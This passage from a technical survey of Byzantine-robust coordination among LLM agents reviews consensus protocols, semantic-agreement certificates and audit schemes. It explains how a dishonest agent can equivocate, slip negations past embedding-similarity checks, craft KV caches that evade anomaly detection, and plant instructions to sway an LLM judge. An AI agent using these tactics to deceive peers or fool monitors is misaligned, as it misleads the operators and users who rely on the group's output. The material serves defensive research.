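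The main tests used groups of seven agents with six "Byzantine" members, where the classical limit is two. In fully connected groups, the classifier version raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14.3% to 100% on both ten math problems and ten safety questions. When the models stated their own confidence, the share on the safety questions rose only from 25.7% to 30%.

But the six members were weaker models given ordinary prompts, not dishonest agents. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The extended version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), lists "attack strategies", but these only vary where the weaker models are placed in the network. All seven agents followed the protocol, so none equivocated.

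The method also assumes that each agent has one answer and one confidence, and that all its neighbors receive both unchanged. It never compares what different neighbors received. If A told B "passed" and D "failed", each with a confidence of 1.0, the rule meant to protect the group would help A split it, because B and D would each adopt the version they received unless they were already certain.

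### Letting the recipient judge

Lee and colleagues object that a dishonest agent can simply claim to be certain. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), recipients rate the answers instead. Each agent first answers the question and has its own model rate that answer from 0 to 1. Every round then has four steps:

1. The agent sends its current answer to its neighbors, the agents with which it has a direct channel.
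2. Its model works through the problem and rates each neighbor's answer.
3. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to a preset number F, but only those it rated below its own.
4. Its model reads the remaining answers with their ratings, and either writes a new answer or keeps the old one.

This takes far more computation than relaying messages. Seven agents make 91 model calls to answer one question in six rounds.

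SAC assumes that no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbors. Because each agent may ignore F neighbors, the network also needs spare connections, or the filter could split the group. Lee and colleagues require the network to be *(F + 1)-robust*. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that group. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, which allows F = 3, and one of four agents is 2-robust, which allows F = 1. The ring described earlier, in which B and D can reach each other only through A or C, is not 2-robust, because dividing it into the pairs A–B and C–D leaves every agent with just one neighbor outside its pair.

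Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues prove that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it rated below every reliable agent's answer, and that at least one agent's answers can still reach the whole network after filtering. They infer that reliable agents stay connected to one another, but this does not follow if the lies are convincing. In a group of seven with three dishonest members, each honest agent has three honest neighbors. If an honest agent rates the three lies highly and its honest neighbors' answers below its own, it discards all three honest answers and keeps all three lies.

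The table shows results for fully connected groups of seven agents. The first four tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one dishonest one, and the last test had four strong agents and three dishonest ones. The dishonest agents always claimed a confidence of 1.0 when the group used CP-WBFT.

| Test | Strong model | Average accuracy of strong agents before discussion | Honest majority correct with SAC | Honest majority correct with CP-WBFT |
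|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

SAC mostly kept the strong agents from getting worse. Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from taking a majority vote, since the strong agents' own accuracy rose only from 68% to 72%. On HMMT-25, the GPT-5.6-sol agents would have done better without communicating with other agents.

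Lee and colleagues' definition of an adversarial agent includes sending different neighbors inconsistent information, but their experiments did not test this. Each dishonest agent sent all its neighbors the same stored reply, which a weak model had written in answer to an unrelated query. A competent recipient should find such a reply easy to reject, so the table provides little evidence about carefully made lies and none about conflicting ones.

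### Separate judges and reliable broadcast

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes a system with no leader who could hold up the decision. Worker agents answer the user's question in parallel, without seeing one another's answers. A separate group of evaluator agents rates every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and the evaluators send one another their ratings. For each answer, every evaluator then calculates the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of ratings. A few extreme ratings move this point much less than they would move an average. The system selects the answer with the highest resulting score.

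This design explicitly accounts for equivocation. It assumes that agents sign their messages and that message delays have a known limit. It sends both answers and ratings by reliable broadcast.

The median alone would not stop a dishonest evaluator from splitting the honest votes. Suppose five evaluators rate answers P and Q on one criterion, so the geometric median is the ordinary median. The four honest evaluators rate P at 10, 12, 16 and 18, and all rate Q at 14. The fifth also rates Q at 14, but it tells two of the honest evaluators that it rates P at 0 and the other two that it rates P at 20. The first two calculate a median of 12 for P and choose Q. The other two calculate 16 and choose P. All four have calculated correctly, and one dishonest evaluator in five is within the design's limit, but the user receives two honest votes for each answer. With reliable broadcast, all four would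 have used the same fifth rating.

The experiments did not include this attack. The simulated dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and the dishonest evaluators gave full marks to dishonest workers and zero to honest ones. The system answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting schemes. The researchers estimated those two scores by assuming how highly the leader's answer would rank, so the comparison is rough.

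They also tested one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of dishonest ones. The right answer won with up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, the dishonest worker's answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Honest ratings of a good answer can vary a lot, which lets dishonest evaluators shift the median.

### Agreeing on a number

Byzantine agents cannot equivocate in the number game that Berdoz and colleagues designed. They may propose anything but must send everyone the same message.

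Each honest agent starts with a number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents propose a number, give a reason and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if the honest agents all hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

Of 600 runs without Byzantine agents, 41.6% succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Mentioning possible Byzantine agents in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

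When Berdoz and colleagues added Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones, the success rate collapsed with just one. The honest agents seldom settled on a bad number and usually ran out of time instead. The Byzantine agent's own vote could not block agreement, because ending the game took six of nine votes and the honest agents had eight. It stopped the group by influencing what the honest agents proposed and how they voted, which did not require telling different agents different things.

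*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) adds a simple filter to a similar game. Before an agent's model sees the proposals, ordinary code removes the f lowest and f highest. With 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B and two Byzantine agents, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% across ten runs. With no Byzantine agents and f = 6, it still raised the rate from 60% to 100%.

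The Byzantine agents in these tests proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. Every agent broadcast a single proposal per round, so this study did not test equivocation either.

In theory, though, a filter of this kind can withstand it. Suppose the supplier group has to estimate a delivery time in days. B starts with 20, C with 24 and D with 30. A tells B and C "0" and tells D "50". Each of the three removes the lowest and highest of the four numbers it holds and averages the other two:

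- B and C hold 0, 20, 24 and 30, so they move to 22.
- D holds 20, 24, 30 and 50, so it moves to 27.

The gap between the honest agents has shrunk from 10 days to 5. Whatever A sends to each agent, the gap at least halves in every round, so B, C and D can get arbitrarily close with enough rounds. The method needs the usual 3f + 1 agents and timely messages. It also needs code to calculate the average, because a language model that picks its own next number may not pick the average.

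### Seeing only some of the messages

In the number games on fully connected networks, every agent saw all the proposals. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested what happens when agents see only some of what their peers announce. Four agents play five rounds of Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent announces one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. Hunting hare always earns 3, and hunting stag earns nothing if anyone hunts hare.

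In some runs, the prompt specified which words the agents could see. In others, the software hid the same words without notifying the agents. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, with no adversary present.

| Words each agent sees | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Those of two neighbors | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except for the central agent itself | 0% | 80% |

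El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fails because agents worry about players they cannot see, not because they lack information. But the prompts that described visibility also urged agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompts left out the number of players and hid the past actions of players whose words the agent could not see. Cooperation differed by 30 points between the two kinds of prompt even when agents saw every word, so the wording must explain part of the effect.

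In separate runs, one agent, the adversary, always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. It sent the same word to everyone who heard it, so it broke a promise but did not equivocate. Unanimity was impossible in these runs, so the other agents' choices are more informative. When all words were visible, they hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. When they knew that they could see only the central agent's word, they hunted stag in 13% of their choices over the whole game if that agent was the adversary, and in 28% if it was honest.

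A central agent could equivocate without being caught, like the orchestrator in the earlier example, but El Mir and colleagues did not test this because their code gave the adversary a fixed word. Based on their results, an operator might hide a network's restrictions from its agents to keep them cooperative, but agents that do not know they are missing messages have little reason to ask their peers for them.

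### When each version looks plausible

Filtering limits equivocation if each recipient can recognize a bad version by itself. Trimming works this way for extreme numbers. SAC can work this way for math problems, because if A sends B and D different answers, at least one is wrong, and a capable recipient should give it a low rating. SAC's guarantee about ratings still holds under equivocation, since it depends only on what one recipient received and how many of its neighbors are Byzantine, but the guarantee does not ensure that B and D keep the same answers.

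The supplier's verdict is different because only A has access to the checks, so B and D cannot work out the result for themselves. "Supplier X passed" and "supplier X failed" are both believable, and code cannot trim either as an extreme value. B may well keep "passed" and D "failed". If they then exchange their own conclusions, as SAC requires, each sees that the other disagrees, but neither learns that A caused the disagreement. The two verdicts also have no midpoint for B and D to move toward.

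Even when recipients could check an answer, a good argument may persuade them to distrust their own answer. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that SAC and CP-WBFT help only partly against well-formed, persuasive messages. They also found that SAC makes agreement on a number less likely even without an attack.

A group can combine the two approaches by sending answers through reliable broadcast and filtering them afterwards, as the leaderless design does. B and D then judge the same text, though both may still wrongly accept it.

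The software should also store every signed message before it filters anything. In the delivery example, B discards A's "0" and D discards A's "50" as outliers. If A signed both values for the same slot, those two messages together prove that A equivocated.

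## Comparing messages written in natural language

A program can easily check whether two numbers, such as "0" and "50", are different, but comparing the meaning of two sentences is harder. An honest agent may word the same verdict in two ways, and a dishonest agent can reverse a verdict by adding "not". Either change produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two texts differ but not whether the difference matters.

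### Four pairs of messages

Two tools are commonly used to compare the meaning of texts. An *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Texts about similar things tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Software calculates the *cosine similarity* of two vectors, which is 1 when their directions are the same, and treats the texts as equivalent if the similarity is above some threshold. A *contradiction check*, or natural language inference (NLI), uses a model to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

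Suppose A sends B and D the following messages. The last two columns give expected results based on published tests of similar sentences, but a particular model may do better or worse.

| To B | To D | Hash | Embedding comparison | Contradiction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supplier X passed the check." | "We found no problems with X." | Different | Less similar than the other pairs, so a false alarm is possible | No contradiction |
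| "Supplier X has passed the check." | "Supplier X has not passed the check." | Different | Nearly identical | Contradiction |
| "Pay X a deposit of $2,000." | "Pay X a deposit of $20,000." | Different | Nearly identical | Contradiction, if the model notices the number |
| "X passed, provided that it renews its insurance by March." | "X passed." | Different | Very similar | Probably no contradiction |

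Only the first pair is harmless, but an embedding comparison is most likely to flag that one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited an embedding-based check in a working agent system that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", but the two versions had a similarity of 0.96, and the check only flagged pairs below 0.60. It did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should".

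Reversing an instruction usually changes fewer words than rewording it. In Frias's examples, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful rewording shared about 6%. Cosine similarity mostly follows the wording, so it rates the reversal as closer. The best embedding models could tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared equally many words with the original, but ordinary messages rarely meet that condition, and no single threshold worked. The test sets were small and Frias audited only one deployed system, but other results agree. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "very well" into a long sentence about research grants lowered the similarity to 0.96, while negating the sentence left it at 0.98. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching questions such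 as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the right one of two answers that differed only in a number. The models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Contradiction checks suit the task better, but their accuracy depends on the model and the text. The small NLI model that Frias tried did well on one set of instructions but little better than chance on a set written separately. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) found that an NLI model recognized paraphrases correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-4o 98%, on 400 short items that people had labeled. Long texts are harder. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o was right about 75% of the time when it had to find contradictions within whole documents. Newer models probably do better.

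Even a perfect contradiction check would miss the fourth pair in the table, because both messages are true if X renews its insurance. D may still approve an order that B would hold back. A stricter rule requiring each message to imply the other would raise many false alarms. In the off-record experiment of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, agents with no added reason to please their partner almost always named the same option in private and in public, but a classifier found that one text implied the other in only 32.7% of those pairs. In 65.2%, it found neither implication nor contradiction, because the two texts gave somewhat different reasons.

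When a model judges meaning, agent A can also write its message to influence that judgment, for example by including instructions to the model. *Signed but Not Safe* compared an LLM with ordinary code as the final check on a list of requirements. Under attack, the LLM let violations through at a rate 20.1 percentage points higher than the code did. An outsider who repeats the judgment may also get a different answer, so the model's judgment is weaker evidence than two conflicting signed messages.

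### Certifying that a committee agrees

Committees of LLM agents have a similar difficulty when several members reach one conclusion in different words. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and colleagues designed a protocol to certify agreement in meaning. Each of n agents, up to f of them Byzantine, submits a verdict on a claim, a confidence, a list of evidence and a short written rationale. Reliable broadcast gives all honest agents the same submissions, and an embedding model turns each submission into a direction. A round then ends in one of three ways:

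- *Semantic commit*: at least 2f + 1 agents support the leading verdict with similar submissions, meaning that all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37°) of one of them. The record contains the verdict and a rounded embedding from the middle of that group.
- *Verdict commit*: the submissions are too varied, but the leading verdict has at least 2f + 1 supporters and is at least one vote ahead. The record contains only the verdict and the vote count.
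- *Abort*: the round meets neither set of conditions, and the protocol records why.

For either kind of commit, 2f + 1 different agents must sign a hash of the record, and their signatures form a *quorum certificate*. Since at most f signers are Byzantine, at least f + 1 honest agents have signed every certified record. The certificate doesn't show that the verdict is true.

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 50 claims about climate, using ten GPT-4o-mini agents, two of them Byzantine. They proved that comparing rationales doesn't let a committee safely accept more verdicts than counting votes does.

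When two of ten agents are Byzantine, a verdict that leads by three votes is also the most popular one among the honest agents, because it stays ahead after two dishonest votes are removed. Similar rationales give this guarantee if more than (n + f)/2 agents share them, where n is the number of agents and f is the number of Byzantine agents. Here, that means at least seven agents. But if seven agents support one verdict, at most three can support another, so the lead is at least four and a plain vote count would also accept the verdict. In general, a group larger than (n + f)/2 has a lead greater than f, which Xu and colleagues call the *containment lemma*. When they ran the vote-count and rationale rules at this level of safety, both accepted exactly the same claims, 72% of them when the Byzantine agents answered without seeing the honest submissions and 64% when they saw the submissions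 first.

They also found a flaw in their own protocol. On one claim, five honest agents answered "insufficient evidence" and three answered "support". Both Byzantine agents chose "support", which made the vote 5 to 5. The published rule for ties favored "support", and the five submissions on that side were similar enough for a semantic commit. A tie was therefore enough for the protocol to certify the honest minority's view, even though two of the five agents behind it were Byzantine.

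The flaw arose because the protocol checked the lead before a verdict commit but not before a semantic commit. The fix adds four lines of code that require a lead of at least one vote before either kind of commit. This removed the bad result. The share of claims accepted fell from 90% to 88% in the setting where the attackers answered blind and stayed at 92% in the other setting. A one-vote lead prevents this attack but doesn't guarantee the verdict the honest agents prefer, which would still require a three-vote lead.

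### Why counting words beat a trained model

Comparing rationales could still be useful if it kept corrupted reasoning out of the record. The protocol's original attacks could not test this, because the attackers nearly always chose a different verdict from most honest agents and so ended up in a different group. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote attacks that keep the popular verdict and cite only real evidence. Some widen or narrow a conclusion, for example by changing its time span, and others replace the reasoning with an argument the evidence does not support.

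They measured how well several tests separate such attacks from honest submissions using AUROC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest submission. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table also gives the share of attacks each test catches when its threshold is set to falsely flag 5% of honest submissions. The ranges cover both types of attack, with and without an instruction to imitate the honest agents' style.

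| Test | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.621–0.744 | 0–8% |
| Overlap of words | 0.865–0.982 | 38–80% |
| Overlap of cited evidence | 0.552–0.614 | 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge (10 claims only) | 0.775–0.877 | 10–50% |
| NLI model (10 claims only) | 0.651–0.654 | 5–25% |

The word test uses no trained model. It collects the words that more than half of the other agents used and measures how much of this vocabulary each submission shares. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to the way embedding models are trained, which makes their output reflect topic and stance rather than wording. These attacks preserve topic and stance but change a few telling words, and the word test counts every word. The word test also gives every agent exactly the same result, whereas repeating the embedding in a second software environment changed some values by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.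 Even differences this small produce different hashes, and rounding the values first only makes a mismatch less likely.

The embedding test could barely distinguish attacks from honest submissions, because the honest submissions varied so much among themselves. In a pilot with ten claims, the typical honest submission was 0.53 radians from the middle of the honest group, and a tenth of them were more than 0.99 away. For the four kinds of attack, the typical distance was between 0.58 and 0.85. A limit wide enough to accept 90% of honest submissions would therefore also accept most attacks, and the protocol's limit of 0.65 already excluded many honest submissions. Results were similar in the larger set of 50 claims, where accepting 90% of honest submissions required a limit of 0.94.

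Two honest agents may reach the same verdict even though one stresses a temperature record and the other a gap in the data. An attacker can equivocate just by changing "some" to "all". Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter based on meaning can work for agents this varied, but the word test's results on the same texts suggest that the limit applies only to certain kinds of comparison.

### Shorter answers and missing texts

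How much honest messages vary depends partly on how much freedom agents have in writing them. Xu and colleagues gave new agents eight of the claims and three output formats: a rationale of up to 120 words, fixed slots for items such as quantity and scope, and an answer of at most six words.

| Format | Typical honest distance | Limit that keeps 90% of honest answers | Typical attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
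| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed slots | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answer | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

The typical distance between honest messages was about twenty times smaller with short answers than with free text, while the distances for attacks stayed the same. With short answers, a threshold could finally separate the two groups. Software could also compare the text directly, without an embedding model, because most honest answers were nearly identical. Fixed slots helped much less, probably because agents still filled them with different evidence and quantities. The attacks in this test were cruder than the earlier ones, so the measured gaps may overstate how easily attacks can be detected.

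Embeddings had one advantage, which was in checking later statements after the original texts were gone. An organization might delete agents' messages for privacy reasons but keep the certified record, and an auditor might later receive a statement of what the committee concluded and why. Xu and colleagues tested whether the auditor could tell 150 faithful statements from 200 with altered reasoning, all with the right verdict. With the record's rounded embedding, or *sketch*, the AUROC was 0.741. With a hash of the original texts it was exactly 0.500, since neither faithful paraphrases nor altered statements match the hash. A record of the verdict alone also scored 0.500.

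The sketch is a weak detector. When it falsely flagged 5% of faithful statements, it caught 21% of altered ones, and it did worse on changes of scope (AUROC 0.617) than on replaced reasoning (0.770). If the auditor has all the original texts, the sketch adds nothing, because the auditor can recompute it from them.

### From a committee to one agent's two messages

All of these results compare different agents' answers to one question, and reliable broadcast had already prevented any agent from getting two versions of its own answer accepted. Applying the results to whether A told B and D the same thing is therefore an uncertain inference that could be wrong in either direction.

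The comparison might be easier when one agent writes both messages. Two reports from A should vary less than reports from eight agents with different instructions, and honest variation disappears if software copies one text to both peers. But A can make a much smaller change than the attackers in the study did. "Supplier X has passed" and "Supplier X has not passed" differ by one word, so the word test that did best on the committee would rate them as very similar. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who keeps the honest vocabulary but reverses the relation between the words would defeat the test, but they did not try this attack.

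The off-record experiment is a closer match because it compares two texts that one agent wrote at the same point in a conversation. When agents had a reason to please their partner, the average cosine similarity between their private and public texts fell only from 0.730 to 0.660. Comparing the options they named revealed about twice as many changes of position as checking the prose for contradictions, and didn't require a model.

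### Fixed fields for common claims

That result suggests having the agent put the information it must give every recipient in fixed fields, separate from any explanations. For the supplier check, the common part of A's message might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Slot | Supplier task, step 3 |
| Recipients | B, C, D |
| Subject | Supplier X |
| Verdict | Passed (the alternatives are "failed" and "no result") |
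| Condition | Insurance renewal by March 31 |
| Evidence | Hash of the full report |

A's model writes the report and fills in the fields once. Ordinary code then rejects values that are not on the permitted list, puts the fields into a standard form, signs them and sends every recipient the same bytes. *Signed but Not Safe* proposes using the standard form that A2A already applies to Agent Cards. B and D can then compare hashes instead of interpreting sentences. A different hash means a different claim, whether A changed "passed" to "failed", raised a price or dropped the condition.

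Peers should forward the signed fields unchanged. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that models distort information when they repeatedly rewrite or translate a text. A reworded copy would also no longer match A's signature.

A can still write each peer a different explanation, which allows legitimate tailoring, such as giving B more technical detail. The explanation needs its own slot, like the bank records in the earlier example. It should also include the hash of the fields it explains, so that A cannot later attach it to another verdict.

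Existing systems divide messages in this way. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings, has an optional message format with one line for the sender's state, one for an observation and one short sentence of free text. Code rejects quantities the agent has invented. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, checks database fields for exact matches where possible and uses GPT-4.1 only for fields such as descriptions of damage. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 such comparisons. That is reliable enough to choose which differences a person should review, but an operator would want stronger evidence before expelling an agent.

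Fixed fields have several limits:

- *Shared meaning.* B may take "passed" to mean a safety check and D a credit check. *PCM* describes a similar problem with its claims, where the difficulty lies in making every implementation interpret them identically.
- *Missing options.* If a verdict does not fit the permitted values, A has to distort it or move the important part into the explanation.
- *Contradictory commentary.* A can send B and D the same "passed" and add, for D only, "I would not rely on this check". The fields match, but D may now reject X.
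- *Quality of reasoning.* *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes reports that strict output formats make models reason less well, though researchers dispute the size of the effect. A model can avoid some of this by reasoning in free text first and filling in the fields afterward.

The commentary problem is the most serious because it lets A evade the comparison. For important decisions, the peers' software could act on the fields alone, or the group could require A to send everyone the same explanation, word for word. Sending identical explanations is better when peers don't need different ones, because hashes then cover the whole message.

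### Messages that a text record misses

Some agents send each other a *key-value (KV) cache* as well as text. This cache consists of large arrays of numbers in which a language model stores intermediate results as it reads and writes, and which it uses to generate further text. If both agents run the same model, the recipient can continue from the sender's internal state instead of reading a summary.

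Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied a group of specialists that each hold part of the evidence and send a coordinator both a short visible statement and their cache. On 65 HiddenBench tasks with the model Qwen3-4B, the coordinator gave the exact answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% when specialists sent only text. The caches totaled about 279 megabytes per task.

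The coordinator could not tell from a specialist's visible statement whether its cache was sound. When one specialist replaced part of its cache with random values, accuracy fell from 32.3% to zero, though its statement still looked plausible. Filtering specialists by their statements raised accuracy only to 15.4%. A check for unusually large values caught the corrupted cache every time and restored accuracy. However, an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model could design a harmful cache with values of normal size, which cut accuracy to 7.7% and escaped the check in all 65 cases.

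A could use this channel to equivocate by sending B and D the same sentence with different caches. The texts and their hashes would match, so peers gossiping about them would miss the equivocation unless they also compared the caches. Neither Brito and Baquero nor other published work on this channel appears to have tested this attack.

Brito and Baquero bind the visible statement to the cache with a message authentication code that covers the sender, the session, the statement and a hash of the cache. In their tests, the receiver accepted all 774 honest packages and rejected all 295 altered ones. This protects a cache after it leaves the sender, but a dishonest sender can authenticate a harmful cache, or a different one for each peer. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a secret pattern in the cache's values. Its detector verified all 1,500 marked caches without a false alarm.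 But A has its own key, so it could still mark two different caches correctly. B and D could not check the marks themselves, because verification needs keys that the system's operator holds.

For peers to detect that A sent them different caches, A would have to sign the cache's hash along with the text and send every recipient an identical copy. Two different signed hashes for one slot would then prove that A sent different caches, but the peers could not tell what the difference meant. They also could not recompute the cache to find out which version was honest unless their hardware and software reproduced every value exactly. If the whole group must be able to check a claim, A can send text alone and give up the extra accuracy.

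## Deciding who is to blame

An investigator can compare two conflicting signed messages, but a missing message leaves nothing to compare. Suppose A was due to pass task 17 to B. B reports that nothing came, and A says it sent the task on time. Either A never sent it, or B received it and threw it away. A can produce a signed copy, but it could have signed that copy afterwards. A could clear itself if B had signed an acknowledgement, as PeerReview requires, but a dishonest B would not sign one.

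### Blaming a pair of agents

Laws and colleagues point out that only a trusted third party who observed every exchange could tell these cases apart. Their auditor therefore blames the link between the two agents and puts both agents in the blame set.

By *Proposition 1*, if B rejects a message from A because a signature is invalid, or because B finds a broken hash link when checking the full trace, at least one of the two is malicious. If both were honest, A would have signed correctly and extended only a valid trace, the network would have delivered the message unaltered, and B's checks would have succeeded.

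Theorem 3 covers the case where no result reaches the user by the deadline. The auditor asks every agent for the longest trace of the task it has seen, and finds the last delegation in the longest valid one. At least one of the two agents in that delegation is malicious. Suppose the trace ends with A delegating to B. If both were honest, B would have received the task in time and either passed it on or returned a result. Passing it on would have created a longer trace, which B would have given to the auditor, and returning a result would have met the deadline.

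Both results assume that messages between honest agents always arrive unaltered and that malicious agents do not collude. Theorem 3 also requires a known limit, ε, on delivery delay and clock differences combined. An honest agent must send its next message before D − ε, where D is the deadline, and may delegate only to an agent that can do the same. This is hard for LLM agents to guarantee, because A can't know how long B's model will take. B's software would need a timer that returns whatever is ready. Even then, if B's machine loses power, the auditor will accuse two honest agents.

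Rejections for other reasons need more care. Suppose A forks task 17 by sending different versions of step 1 to B and D, and both honestly delegate step 2 to C. C accepts B's message and rejects D's, because it accepts each step of a task only once. Blaming the link between D and C would implicate two honest agents. Proposition 1 does not apply, since D's signatures and hashes are valid. C should keep the rejected trace, because it and the accepted trace together contain A's two signed versions of step 1, which prove that A equivocated.

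### Narrowing the suspicion

If one task fails between A and B and another between A and D, and only one agent is malicious, it must be A. If two agents may be malicious, they could be B and D, so it takes a failure with a third partner to prove that A is malicious. In general, if up to f agents may be malicious, A must be one of them once it has appeared in blamed pairs with more than f different partners, because otherwise all of those partners would be malicious.

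Laws and colleagues suggest a reputation scheme, in which honest agents build up a clean record with their other partners while blame concentrates on the malicious one. A malicious agent A can avoid this by always failing with the same partner, B, and behaving perfectly with C and D. For example, A can sign a delegation to B, never send it, and show it to the auditor later. After a hundred such failures, the evidence still fits B being at fault as well as it fits A being at fault.

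The group could forbid A and B to delegate to each other but let both keep working with everyone else. If f = 1 and A then started dropping tasks it shares with C, the group would know that A is to blame. Expelling both agents after the first failure would be worse, because each malicious agent could then get an honest one expelled too.

### Receipts from the receiving side

Some disputes would be easier to settle if the recipient routinely signed a record of what it received. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes this for every service an agent calls, including other agents reached over A2A. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

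1. The agent presents an authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public log.
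4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, then verifies and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt without a service's key. Each receipt adds only 467 bytes and about half a millisecond of computing time for the service.

If B signs a receipt for task 17, B can no longer claim that the task never arrived. Receipts could also expose equivocation to A's owner, who would see that B and D recorded different hashes for a message that should have been identical. B and D could not compare the hashes from the log, because they cannot decrypt each other's receipts. A receipt shows only what the recipient claims A sent, so if A did not sign the message, D could issue a receipt for a "failed" that A never wrote.

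Several gaps remain:

- *No call, no receipt.* If A never contacts B, the log is empty, which looks the same as if A had nothing to do. A dishonest B can create the same gap by refusing to issue a receipt.
- *Colluding services.* A service that works with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. Figuera's only remedy is to look for receipts from other services involved in the same action.
- *Repeated receipts.* A service can sign a second receipt for one event. The owner's software merges receipts that match in every detail, with times rounded down to the second, but the service could put a later time on the copy.
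- *Incomplete searches.* A log that holds twenty matching receipts may return only ten, and all ten will pass every check.

Services also have little reason to take part. Figuera reported in May 2026 that none had adopted the protocol.

### An honest agent that signs twice

Two conflicting messages with valid signatures look like much stronger evidence than a missing receipt. But an honest operator's agent can produce them after an ordinary software failure:

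- *10:01.* A's software saves its state, which includes task 17 but no answer yet.
- *10:02.* The model writes "supplier X passed". A signs this as step 1 and sends it to B.
- *10:04.* The connection hangs, the software times out, and A restarts from the state saved at 10:01.
- *10:05.* The model answers again. This time it reads an ambiguous line in the supplier's file differently and writes "supplier X failed". A signs this as step 1 and sends it to D.

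A counts as malicious under Theorem 2 of Laws and colleagues. The proof relies on A's record of accepted steps, but here that record only stops A from accepting task 17 again, not from finishing it twice. A broke the protocol, but nobody intended to mislead B or D. Neither message shows that A restarted between sending the two.

Ordinary code can prevent this if it stores each message before sending it and answers every retry with the stored text:

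1. The model writes its answer, and the code builds the complete message, including the slot, receiver and timestamp.
2. The code saves the message under its slot and waits for confirmation that the disk has stored it.
3. It signs the message and sends it.
4. After a timeout or restart, it looks up the slot. If it finds a message there, it sends exactly the same text again without calling the model.

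If A crashes before saving the message, it has sent nothing, so the model can safely answer again. If A crashes later, the code sends the stored message. B may then receive two identical copies, but it ignores the second. The stored messages must be kept separate from the state that A restores after a crash. Otherwise, restoring the state from 10:01 would erase the message saved at 10:02.

Ethereum's validators face the same problem. The validator program described in Sigma Prime's *Slashing Protection* records every block and vote it signs in a database and checks it before signing anything else. The program also locks the database file while it runs, but the lock would not stop a second copy on another machine, which would have its own file. *EIP-3076* (Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan, 2020) defines a standard file for moving a key's signing history along with the key when an operator switches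 programs.

Ethereum developers noted on GitHub that relying on the disk adds another point of failure. They considered having a restarted validator stay silent until the current voting period ends. Likewise, until a task's deadline passes, an agent that has lost its stored messages could sign nothing for that task if it may already have answered it. The agent might then end up in a blamed pair for missing the deadline, but that is better than signing conflicting messages that look like proof of malice.

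### Checking an answer by running the model again

An investigator might try to settle the matter by rerunning A's model on the same input to see what it writes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes such replay checks to establish whether an agent ran the model it declared. The previous agent signs a hash of the input it sent, so A cannot later invent an input that would justify its answer.

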